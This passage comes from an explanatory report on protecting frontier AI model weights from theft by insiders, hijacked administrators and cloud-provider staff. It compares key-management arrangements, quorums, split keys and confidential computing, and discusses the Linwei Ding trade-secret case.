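Screening is still worthwhile. For SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, RAND recommends background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. That is a good reason to give employees an easy way to report concerns. But in most cases nobody noticed, or nobody said so, and the figure leaves out thieves who were never caught.

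A developer can also reduce the insider's knowledge advantage. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, so that any attempt to open it raises an alarm. Most employees wouldn't know about the decoy. But many experts think such traps are ineffective, and a researcher who knows where the real file is has little reason to touch a fake one.

### Researchers, administrators and provider operators

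These three kinds of insider need separate treatment because encryption at rest blocks different things for each.

What a *researcher* can steal depends mostly on how the developer has set up the work. If the job includes using the loader role, the researcher can request the file and receive readable weights, and encryption protects only other models whose keys the researcher has no permission to use. If the researcher only sends the model questions and gets answers back, the key policy blocks a direct read of the file.

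An *administrator* manages keys and permissions. In the running example, the encryption only forces a dishonest administrator to change the permissions before reading the file, and somebody might notice the change. An insider can avoid notice more easily than a hijacker, because the insider knows which changes are routine and may also review the alerts. The reviewer should therefore be someone who can't edit the permissions.

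A *provider operator* works for the cloud company and has no role in the developer's account. Encryption at rest is most useful against this insider, because it protects weights on stolen disks and backups. But an operator with enough control over the services that decrypt the file, or over a server running the model, might be able to get readable weights without using the developer's account.

A person can also belong to two of these groups. For example, a researcher who helps run the model servers has some of an administrator's powers.

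### How many people should have access?

For SL3, RAND suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access to the weights. People who only send the model text and get text back don't count towards these limits.

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people | What one of them could take in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Running their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out | 100 | The whole 1 TB file in about 83 years, at 1 GB a month |
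| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 | Nothing over the network. The thief would have to get a storage device in and out of the room |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 | The whole file, but only if several people, including a senior executive, approve the copy |

Under the 1 GB monthly allowance, one of RAND's examples, 100 people working together could take the whole file in ten months, although the limit looks very safe for one person. A thief may not need the whole file, since a compressed or partial copy can still be useful. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the actual size. One person would then need a little over eight years, and 100 people would need one month.

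A stricter example in the same study limits total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is under 10 GB for everyone combined, while one researcher using the full monthly allowance would take out 12 GB a year. A developer with a model of this size should set the total first and then divide it among the researchers.

The main reason to limit numbers is that each additional person is another possible thief and another account to hijack. Suppose each person with full access has a 1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such event among *n* people is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

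| People with full access | Chance of at least one event in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |

The 1% is made up, and real risks are not independent, since one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues. But the calculation shows why small individual risks can add up to a serious risk for the company.

Some experts RAND consulted strongly asserted that weights can't be secure unless a developer drastically cuts the number of people authorised to access them, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts also had a heated debate about limiting output, which some thought extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work.

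RAND argues that better interfaces can reduce much of the conflict between security and productivity. A researcher who is fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) can send in data and receive results without reading the file. I find this persuasive for most staff, but less so for people who study the inside of the model. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights, so it wouldn't meet the SL3 rules. Those researchers would need new tools or have to work in the isolated room, and some of them are doing safety research that a developer shouldn't want to slow down.

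A limit on how many people can copy the weights also has to cover the programs that act for them. If 20 people can copy the weights and each runs several AI agents with the same permissions, many more than 20 actors can do so. Similarly, anyone who can change the loader's code may be able to make it send the weights elsewhere. RAND treats edits to such code as sensitive and asks for at least two people to approve them.

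### Break-glass access

Many of these limits can fail if somebody has break-glass access, which bypasses the normal controls for emergencies or compliance. The experts RAND consulted said that people in operations, the legal department or law enforcement may have it. This access worried the researchers because it can give someone every relevant encryption key, and because some of the departments that have it are easier to attack.

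Suppose the developer in the running example gives its legal department a role that can read every file and decrypt with every key, so that lawyers can find documents for a court case. The role also covers the model file, although nobody intended to give lawyers the weights. A thief who tricks one lawyer gets the same access as a thief who hijacks the loader role. The company may not count the lawyer among the people with access to the weights, because the lawyer has never used that access.

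The simplest remedy is to give the legal role no access to the weights. A court case may require emails and contracts, but rarely a terabyte of model parameters. If one does, the company can grant access for that case and remove it afterwards. This fits RAND's SL3 rule that nobody should have persistent access.

Operations staff have a better reason to need emergency access, because someone has to restore service if a mistake locks the loader role out of the key. But they only need to repair the loader's permissions, not read the weights, and a company can require several people to approve the repair. Emergencies should be rare, so every use of the emergency role can trigger an immediate alert. This makes misuse much easier to detect than a suspicious read among the loader's routine ones.

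### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology. According to the prosecution's account in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), he uploaded the documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

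The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a specialised network card. The Department of Justice does not mention model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

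According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had not used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them. In January 2026, the jury nevertheless convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

On 20 August, the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the trade secret convictions. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.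 Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026). In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

Encryption at rest could not protect Google's documents from an employee who had permission to read them. Ding uploaded documents for about 11 months to a service run by Google itself. A developer that watches for uploads to unfamiliar companies could miss this, so its monitoring has to distinguish company accounts from personal ones on the same cloud.

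The case is weaker evidence about weights. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes at 3,000 characters a page, and the model file in the running example is more than 150,000 times as large. Diagrams would narrow the gap, but a limit on outgoing data that stopped someone from taking the weights might still let the documents through. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about research ideas, which people can leak in conversation or by letting someone see a screen. The experts they consulted rated recruiting and manipulating staff as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

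Ding's sentence may also be a weak deterrent. RAND suggests that companies warn employees of severe consequences, but Ding got less than one year in total. Each trade secret count carried a maximum of ten years. An employee who expects a large reward for stolen weights may consider that risk worth taking, though a court might well punish the theft of a frontier model more harshly.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

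Weights got out in the two leaks mentioned earlier, of Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A leak usually means that someone with legitimate access passed the file on. If that happened in these cases, encryption at rest couldn't have prevented it, because a key policy doesn't apply to a readable copy outside the company. A developer that shares weights with outside researchers or customers relies on their security and honesty as well as its own.

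The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights. These cases are consistent with that finding because Ding stole documents rather than weights, and the report distinguishes leaks from thefts. The finding therefore doesn't mean that developers have always kept control of their weights.

Insider thefts may also be especially hard to confirm. If a researcher with permission to read the model file keeps a copy, the log records only an authorised read. The developer may need to find the copy, or catch the researcher using it, to confirm the theft.

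### What customers have to take on trust from the provider

A developer can screen its own staff and see what they do in its account, but it has much less control over the cloud company's employees. The providers' promises about keys, described earlier, are fairly strong. AWS's hardware modules should stop both outsiders and AWS's own staff from copying wrapping keys, and Google restricts which employees can reach the backup of its master key.

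Independent checks support part of this. The FIPS 140-3 validation of AWS's modules is good evidence about the modules themselves, but it doesn't show that the software in front of them passes on only legitimate requests. The US government also runs FedRAMP, a programme that assesses and monitors cloud services against a common set of security controls. RAND asks developers at SL4 to match FedRAMP's "High" controls. A FedRAMP assessment can show that a provider has rules for staff access and follows them when assessors look, but it can't rule out misuse by one operator.

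Even Microsoft couldn't work out how its signing key had got out, so a customer has little chance of investigating what a provider's staff did with a key. The customer therefore has to trust several things at once:

- The provider's services refuse requests that the account's permissions don't allow.
- Operators can't read the file while those services are decrypting it, or from the memory of a running server.
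- Support staff check properly before they reset a key policy.
- The logs the customer receives include anything the provider's staff do with its data.

Keeping the wrapping key outside the provider would reduce some of this dependence, and confidential computing is meant to protect the weights in memory.

A developer can also ask for more than the standard service. At SL3, RAND wants any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material to prove its security is as good as the developer's. It also recommends a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud. At SL4, the developer's hardware needs to be in a separate room, at a minimum. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services couldn't provide the isolation SL4 requires, though a more specialised service might.

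## Which ways of holding keys survive a compromised administrator?

In the running example, an outsider who hijacks the administrator role can give themselves the right to decrypt the model file. Each arrangement below changes one thing about how the developer holds the wrapping key. Most of them give control of the key to somebody else instead of eliminating that control. That can still be a large improvement, depending on how many accounts a thief then has to hijack or how many people they have to persuade.

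### Separating key managers from key users

The cheapest change is to add the key manager role described earlier, so that one group manages the key and another uses it.

This guards against accidents, but not against a dishonest key manager or the hijacked administrator, who can still take on either role. It doesn't make theft any harder for a provider operator. But it causes almost no delay and adds little risk of losing the key.

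Azure Managed HSM, which gives each customer a dedicated cluster of hardware security modules, has a stronger separation between administering the service and using the keys. According to Microsoft, Azure's ordinary permissions control who can create or delete the module, while separate permissions, which the module itself enforces, control access to the keys. Someone who administers the customer's subscription (roughly Azure's equivalent of an AWS account) can delete the module but can't use its keys or grant anyone access to them. Microsoft's *Local RBAC built-in roles for Managed HSM* also describes an administrator role within the module that manages roles and backups but isn't allowed to perform key management operations.

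However, a Global Administrator, who controls the developer's Microsoft login system, can assign the module's administrator role without holding any role on the module. Microsoft says this is "by design", to help customers with setup and recovery. The developer therefore has to guard its login system as carefully as the module.

On Azure and Google Cloud, an administrator who can edit storage permissions can still read the weights without access to the key. The developer could prevent this by encrypting the weights in its own program before uploading them, so that anyone reading them needs permission for both the key and the file.

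### Keeping the key in another account

The developer could instead move the wrapping key to a second AWS account with different administrators. The model file and the loader role stay in the first account, and the key policy lets the loader role decrypt with the key. An attacker who hijacks an administrator's login to the first account can no longer edit the key policy, disable the key or delete it.

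AWS's *Examining the key policy* explains that if a key policy gives another account permission to use the key, that account's administrators can pass the permission on. A developer who admits the whole first account therefore still lets its administrator choose who can use the key. Admitting only the loader role is better, but the administrator can still edit that role's trust policy and assume the role.

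A separate key account therefore prevents a lockout but not a theft. It would offer more protection if the developer also moved the loader role, the model file and the model servers out of the everyday account, because the people who run the company's other systems would then have no control over them.

This protection depends on the two accounts having different administrators with different logins. If one person runs both, a single hijacked login may be enough to defeat it. Separating the accounts adds no protection against an operator at the cloud provider, since both are on the same cloud. The model normally loads as quickly as before, but fixing the key policy requires someone from the other team, and a mistake by that team can stop every server from loading the model.

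### Restrictions from above the account

A company with several AWS accounts can group them into an organisation, with a management account at the top. From there it can set service control policies, which limit what anyone in the accounts below may do. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes the effect as an intersection:

- what a role can do = what the account's permissions allow **and** what the organisation's limits allow

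The limits also apply to each lower account's root user. They hold even if a local administrator gives a role full administrator permissions.

In the running example, the developer could block everyone in the account from changing the loader role, its trust policy or the policy on the wrapping key. The hijacked administrator could still grant new permissions, but these would not override the restriction. The restriction should also cover attaching the loader role to new servers, or the administrator could start a server and use the role from there.

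Service control policies don't apply to people from outside the organisation whom a key policy lets in. AWS's resource control policies can restrict these people because they apply to the key itself. The developer could use one to block decryption by anyone outside the organisation, whatever the key policy allows. A guide from Towards the Cloud says AWS introduced resource control policies in November 2024.

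Neither kind of policy restricts the management account, so whoever controls that account can undo both. According to AWS, turning off service control policies for the whole organisation detaches all of them at once, and turning them back on doesn't reattach them. The developer should therefore keep everyday work out of the management account and give very few people a login.

A badly written limit can lock staff out of services they need, so AWS strongly recommends testing each one on a few accounts first. Legitimate changes to the loader role also have to wait for someone with access to the management account. These drawbacks are small compared with the benefit of closing the administrator's easiest routes to the weights, so setting these limits is probably the best first step for a developer on AWS, although it does nothing about provider operators.

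### Requiring several people to approve a change

With multi-party authorisation, a person who has permission to make a change still can't make it alone. In April, AWS (2026) extended its approval service to AWS Payment Cryptography, which manages cryptographic keys for payments. Customers can now require two or more people to approve the import of a root certificate, which determines what other certificates the service trusts.

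The approval service covers a predefined list of operations, and customers must use it with AWS's organisation and login services. A developer has to check whether the list includes the changes it is worried about, such as an edit to a key policy. If the list doesn't, the developer could let only an automated program edit the policy, and have that program wait for two approvals. Anyone who could change the program's code could then get around the rule. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass multi-party authorisation, whether through a "force submit" option or by reaching the files directly.

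Google Cloud offers a dedicated set of hardware modules, called Single-tenant Cloud HSM, that a quorum of the customer's administrators controls. Each administrator has a control key, which the customer creates outside Google. The customer decides how many administrators have to agree, for example three out of five. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes three stages:

1. An administrator proposes a change, and the system records its current state in a form that nobody can alter.
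2. The required number of administrators approve by signing with their control keys.
3. An administrator carries out the change within 24 hours of the proposal.

The quorum must approve replacing a control key and disabling or deleting the modules, but not decryption. Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture* describes the quorum as an addition to the ordinary permissions for managing the modules, and ordinary permissions still seem to determine who can use each key. If so, an attacker who hijacked an administrator account with permission to edit a key's access policy could give a role the right to decrypt without the quorum's approval. The quorum would then protect the developer better against sabotage than against theft.

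Google Cloud also lets customers revoke its access to the modules at any time, which makes the keys unavailable and the data unreadable. This gives the developer some power over the provider, but it stops the developer's own servers too, so it is an emergency measure.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for companies that want to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft requires two people to authorise operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. At least one must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It also includes advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating these duties so that two people have less opportunity to collude.

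An outsider would have to hijack several accounts to get past a rule that more than one person must approve a change. A dishonest employee may find it easier, because a busy colleague might approve a change that looks routine. Approvals also take time, and somebody has to be available at night to give them.

### Keeping the key outside the cloud

Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes a new option for customers who want the wrapping key on hardware that Microsoft doesn't run. When an Azure service needs to unwrap a data key, Managed HSM forwards the request to the customer's hardware, which unwraps the data key and returns it. The wrapping key never enters Microsoft's systems, and the customer can stop all decryption by disconnecting the hardware.

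This is most useful against a provider operator, who can't copy the wrapping key or use it once the customer has disconnected. Microsoft's support staff can't reset access to it either. But the unwrapped data key and the readable file still pass through Azure, so an operator who controls the right machines might get them during a normal load.

Keeping keys in outside hardware may do little to stop someone who has hijacked an administrator's account. If they give a role permission to decrypt, Azure forwards that role's requests to the hardware like any others, and the hardware would need its own rules to block them. Fortanix's *Group Quorum Policy* describes one such product, which lets customers require several people to approve sensitive operations such as exporting a key. But a thief with the right permissions can have the hardware unwrap data keys without exporting the wrapping key, and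 requiring approval for each unwrapping would delay every new server.

Microsoft advises customers to use external keys only when a law or contract requires it, and says the option isn't meant to increase baseline security. Microsoft has a commercial interest in keeping customers on its own modules, but external keys do add risks. Its uptime guarantee stops where Azure connects to the customer's hardware. If that hardware fails, no server can load the model, and if it is destroyed without a backup, the weights are lost. A developer that mainly fears its own administrators would take on these risks for little benefit.

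### Splitting a key among several people

A developer can also split a key so that nobody has all of it. To split a key *K* between two people, a program picks a random number *R* of the same length. One person gets *R*, and the other gets *K* combined with *R* by an operation called XOR, which compares the two numbers bit by bit. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key, but combining the two with XOR recovers *K*.

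A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets any three out of five people recover the key. A program draws a random parabola whose height at zero is the key, and gives each person one point on it. Three points are enough to determine a parabola. With only two, every possible key remains equally likely. (In practice, the calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit.)

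The shares of a split key have to be combined on some machine, which then briefly has the whole key. A hardware module that enforces a quorum avoids this, because the key stays inside the module and the quorum members only approve its use.

Azure uses a quorum to protect the security domain, the encrypted package a customer needs to rebuild its Managed HSM after a disaster. According to Microsoft, the customer creates at least three key pairs and chooses how many are needed to open the package. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* warns that a thief with the security domain could set up their own copy of the module. If they also had the key backups, they could decrypt the customer's data. The quorum protects only this recovery route, not everyday decryption.

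Requiring more people makes theft harder but loss more likely. Suppose that each year, every holder has a 1% chance of having their share stolen and a separate 1% chance of losing it. If *n* people hold shares and a thief needs *k* of them, the chance of theft is:

- chance of theft = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. The same formula gives the chance of a lockout, except that the sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1, the smallest number of lost shares that leaves fewer than *k*.

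| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that the developer loses too many |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| All 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

The 1% figures are invented, and real risks are not independent. One fire can destroy every share in an office, and one phishing campaign can trick several holders. But the two middle rows show why quorums usually require only some of the holders.

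A split key suits a backup copy of the weights, which people should rarely need to open. It also protects that copy from the provider's operators, as long as the provider never receives enough shares to rebuild the key. A split key is much less practical for the main model file, because servers may need to load the model at any hour.

### Who can edit the last rule?

One objection to all these arrangements is that somebody can always edit the restriction, so a thief can look for whoever has that power. In the running example, an organisation-wide limit stops the administrator from changing the loader role, but the management account can remove the limit. Whoever runs the company's login system may be able to reset that account's password, and the provider's support staff may restore access to anyone who convincingly claims to own the account.

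The Global Administrator's power over Azure's modules is one example of this in a real product, and AWS's approval service had a similar problem. According to AWS (2026), an administrator of the login service could bypass the approval rule by resetting approvers' credentials and voting in their place. Since February 2026, approvers have also had to enter a six-digit code that AWS emails to them. This blocks the direct attack but makes anyone who can read the approvers' email a greater risk.

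The chain of editors can end in a control that no single login can override, which could be a quorum, a hardware limit or a compulsory delay.

A *quorum* can end the chain if it also controls its own membership. Google's does, since adding or replacing a control key requires the quorum's approval. The private keys are created outside Google, so neither Google nor the developer's login administrator can issue a replacement. A thief has to get control keys from several people, and Google recommends storing them on physical tokens. This answers the objection well, but only for operations that need the quorum's approval. It also fails if one person holds enough tokens to approve an operation alone, which Google warns against.

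Nobody can raise a *hardware limit* by editing permissions, so a thief would have to go to the machines to change it. For SL4, RAND recommends limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, for example with low-bandwidth cables. Its suggested limit is 5% of the weights' size per year. For the 1 TB model file, that is 50 GB a year, or less than 13 kilobits per second. Copying the whole file at that rate would take 20 years, although a compressed copy a tenth of the size would take two.

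The same limit would allow about 400 tokens of text per second, at four characters per token. That might be enough for a small research team, but not for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues also rely on a physical limit, which is meant to hold even if nobody detects the theft. Their main use case is a company that runs its most capable models internally for AI research, where less data may need to leave.

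Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The developer then has to trust the manufacturer and anyone else who can use its signing key, because they can change what the chips run. Far fewer thieves could get malicious firmware signed than could phish an administrator, but a leading state might be able to.

A *delay* gives other people time to object. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Otherwise, a thief who had taken over several employees' devices could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. A developer could apply the same rule to key policies and the loader role. The intruder in the eight-minute case would then have had to wait a day, during which the security team could see the proposed change.

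The delay is useful only if somebody reviews the proposals and if any proposal to shorten the delay must also wait. Google's 24-hour limit on proposals is a deadline, not a minimum wait, so a thief with enough control keys could propose and carry out a change within minutes. A compulsory delay also slows honest repairs. If a mistake locks out the loader role, the developer may have to wait a day to fix it, and an emergency exception would give thieves a way around the delay.

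The extra rules make theft much harder, even though somebody always remains in control, as the objection says. A thief would need three physical tokens and a day without anyone objecting, instead of a single password. The developer still has to trust the provider's software to enforce the rules.

### Keys that nobody can recover

RAND's SL5 goes further and bans alternative ways to retrieve keys, so if the holder loses the password or security key, nobody can recover the data.

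The ban would rule out break-glass access, the Global Administrator's power over Azure's modules and the key policy reset that Wittig criticised, because a thief could use any of them too. Ordinary AWS keys therefore don't appear to meet the SL5 rule. Google's single-tenant modules come closer, because Google says it can't help customers regain access if they lose too many control keys to form a quorum.

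If a developer loses the quorum on Google's service, it can still decrypt the weights for a limited time. Decryption works without the quorum, but the quorum has to renew the modules at least every 120 days, or Google disables them automatically. The developer therefore has at most 120 days to decrypt the weights and protect them with a new key, and might have only a few days if the last renewal was months ago. Google also warns that deleting the cloud project containing the modules makes the keys unrecoverable, and recommends locking the project against deletion.

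Permanently losing the weights would be expensive, but a developer that still has the data and code can retrain the model. It can't recall a stolen copy. The SL5 rule therefore makes sense for a model that would be dangerous if stolen. The rule is harder to justify if theft would mainly cost the developer money, because an accidental loss could be just as bad.

A developer can reduce the danger of a lockout by adding spares instead of a recovery route. Google recommends registering at least one extra control key. In the earlier calculation, adding a sixth holder while still requiring three would roughly double the chance of theft but make a lockout more than 60 times less likely. The developer could also keep a second copy of the weights under another key with equally strict rules. These spares don't seem to break RAND's rule, because nobody can use them to avoid the normal approvals.

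Below SL5, a quorum could control the recovery route. AWS offers this for backups in isolated storage, where a group of approvers can restore access if an accident or attack makes the customer's account unavailable. This wouldn't meet the SL5 rule because it is still an alternative route, but it is safer than letting one person persuade a support desk to restore access.

### The loader still gets readable weights

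Google says developers can use keys in its single-tenant modules without changing their code, and Microsoft says the same of applications that use external keys. This convenience also means a thief who hijacks the loader role still receives readable weights, wherever the wrapping key is kept.

Splitting the key can stop the loader role from decrypting the weights alone, if people have to approve every load. But once they approve, the program has a terabyte of readable weights, which an intruder already on the server can wait for and steal. Releasing keys only to machines that pass attestation, which checks what software they are running, would reduce this risk.

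The first column of the table covers anyone who can use the loader role, whether an outsider with a stolen login or an employee. The third column covers an employee who is an administrator. The entries for Azure and Google Cloud assume that the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them.

| Arrangement | Outsider or employee who can use the loader role | Outsider with an administrator's login | Employee who is an administrator | Provider operator |
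|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate key managers and key users | Not stopped | Not stopped if they can edit either role | Not stopped if they can edit either role | No change |
| Key in a separate account | Not stopped | Can't change the key policy, but can take on the loader role | The same, and may have a login for both accounts | No change |
| Organisation-wide restrictions | Not stopped | Stopped from changing the protected roles and key, unless they reach the management account | The same, unless they also run the management account | No change |
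| Multi-party authorisation | Not stopped | Stopped from making the changes it covers, unless they hijack enough approvers | Stopped from making the changes it covers, unless enough colleagues agree | Little change, though Google's customers can revoke its access |
| Key outside the provider | Not stopped | Not stopped, unless the outside hardware has its own rules | The same, and may also run the outside hardware | Can't copy the wrapping key, but might get the weights during a load |
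| Split key, with approval for every load | Has to wait for an approved load | Can't decrypt the file without enough holders, but might get the weights after a load | The same, unless enough holders collude | Can't decrypt the stored file without enough shares, but might get the weights during a load |

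## What protects the weights once they are decrypted for use?

However a developer manages its keys, a server ends up with a terabyte of readable weights in memory. Confidential computing can hide that copy from people who control the server, but only if a thief can't change the rule for releasing the decryption key. Limits on outgoing data leave the weights readable but slow down anyone trying to copy them out.

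### Why a model has to be readable to run

To produce each word, a model multiplies its weights by numbers that represent the text so far, and the chip doing this needs the weights' actual values. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by calculating with numbers that stay encrypted, but it isn't mature enough for the size and speed of AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

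In the running example, the program on the server receives the weights in main memory and passes them to the AI chips, which have their own memory. A terabyte is too much for one chip, so the program spreads the weights over several. They stay there for as long as the server runs the model, which could be weeks.

An intruder who controls the server's operating system can normally read the memory of any program on it, including the weights. Someone who controls the hypervisor, the software cloud companies use to divide one machine among several customers, can normally do the same. Neither needs the loader role or the wrapping key.

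Some attacks bypass the model's software. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes earlier research in which attackers recorded the data passing between a server and its AI chips, or copied the chips' memory over the same connection while it was mostly idle. The attackers could rebuild a model from the raw bytes because AI software stores weights in long, unbroken stretches and in a predictable order.

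### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing runs a program inside an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which is an area of memory that the processor isolates and encrypts. The operating system and hypervisor never have the key to that memory, and the processor turns off debugging tools that could read it.

Because isolation alone doesn't show the developer what is running in the enclave, the hardware also produces a statement called an attestation. It contains a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the software, and is signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

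The key management service can then release the data key only to approved software. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, this takes five steps:

1. The server copies the encrypted model file and its wrapped data key into the enclave, which can't read the file yet.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement containing the software's fingerprint and the public key.
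3. The enclave sends this statement and the wrapped data key to the key management service.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If both are acceptable, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave recovers the data key with the private key, which nobody else has, and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

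The developer has to encrypt the weights before uploading them, because with ordinary storage encryption alone, the storage service would decrypt them before they reached the enclave.

Requiring attestation stops an outsider who has hijacked only the loader role. The outsider can download the encrypted file, but the key management service won't unwrap its data key for a machine that can't present the right attestation. Unlike a split key, attestation doesn't require people to approve every load, so new servers can still start automatically at night.

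### What the approved software has to do

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that it is safe. If the approved program has a function that writes the weights to a file, the enclave will run that function. At SL4, RAND therefore calls for the enclave to run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

A developer might replace a program to fix a security flaw but forget to remove the old version's fingerprint from the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could then start the old version, which still passes attestation, and exploit the flaw to get at the weights.

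Attackers can also target the machines that build the program, because malicious code added there ends up in a program the developer approves. One defence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical program, so two teams can build it separately and compare the results.

### Extending the protection to AI chips

An enclave on the main processor doesn't help much if the weights are unprotected once they leave it for the AI chips. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, has added confidential computing to its last few generations. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100, the first generation to have it, encrypted data travelling to and from the main processor, but not its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. H100s sharing a large model had to communicate through the main processor to stay protected, which is slower.

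The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The chip starts in a protected state and releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the chip's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists this among the improvements, but couldn't test it because no cloud provider yet offered the chips in that mode. Jain and colleagues say the hardware only controls who can read the memory and leaves the weights there unencrypted. Whether the memory is encrypted matters a good deal if an attacker can attach equipment to the chip, but little if the attacker is using a hijacked account.

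### Who can change the release condition?

In a cloud provider's key management service, the rule that the key is released only to approved software is a condition in the key policy. The administrator in the running example can edit that policy, so an outsider who hijacks the administrator role can remove the condition and decrypt the file on an ordinary machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give almost the same example, in which a hijacked AWS administrator gains access to the weights through "a simple policy edit".

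A thief can bypass an enclave that is working correctly, so confidential computing protects weights from a hijacked administrator account only if the developer also guards the release condition, for example with an organisation-wide restriction or a second person's approval. The developer must also guard the list of approved fingerprints, because any program whose fingerprint is added to it can decrypt the weights.

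Another option is to move the key service itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it:

| Where the key service runs | Can a hijacked cloud administrator remove the condition? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's service, in the developer's account | Yes, unless a rule from outside the account prevents it | The developer also has to trust the provider |
| The developer's own service, on its own machine | Not through the cloud account | The developer has to build a secure key service that checks attestations correctly, and protect its network connection |
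| The developer's own service, inside the enclave | Not by editing a key policy, because the key never leaves the enclave | It is difficult to build, and some enclaves have no permanent storage for the key |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the second option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That claim seems too strong, because somebody administers the developer's own machine, and a thief could hijack that person's account instead. The option does help if that person isn't also a cloud administrator.

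The third option is the strictest, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require it. If the enclave has no permanent storage, the service has to keep the key in encrypted memory and never shut down, so a power failure could destroy the key. Somebody also has to decide which new versions of the software can receive the key, and the developer still has to protect that rule.

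A simpler precaution is to keep the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the model. A thief who got the right permissions while it was disconnected would have to wait, and an attempt to reconnect it could trigger an alert. This works much better for a dangerous model used by a few researchers than for a chatbot whose servers start and stop all day.

None of these options protects a readable copy left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying that copy once the encrypted one is ready or training the model inside an enclave from the start. Destroying the copy is easier, but the training machines still hold readable weights for months before then.

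### Is confidential computing ready for frontier models?

In mid-2024, RAND described confidential computing as feasible in the near term but "not production-ready". It was still one of only two points that RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on, and many had raised it without prompting. RAND included it in SL4, but only "when available".

The hardware has improved since then, but large-scale use still seems to be at an early stage. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which announced the joint paper with Pattern Labs, said the company was "researching and building" the technology. It gave weight security as one of two main reasons. The joint paper describes a design and its risks but doesn't report tests of a working system.

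In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still found a "substantial" gap between demonstrations and production systems. They reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were working to close it on Azure, as were Amazon and Anthropic on AWS. Their experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities, but didn't place it among the ten most cost-effective.

One reason for the gap is that isolation also stops the developer's security team from looking inside an enclave to monitor the program or investigate a suspected theft. Different chipmakers' attestations also lack a common format, which makes it harder to check a system that combines their products.

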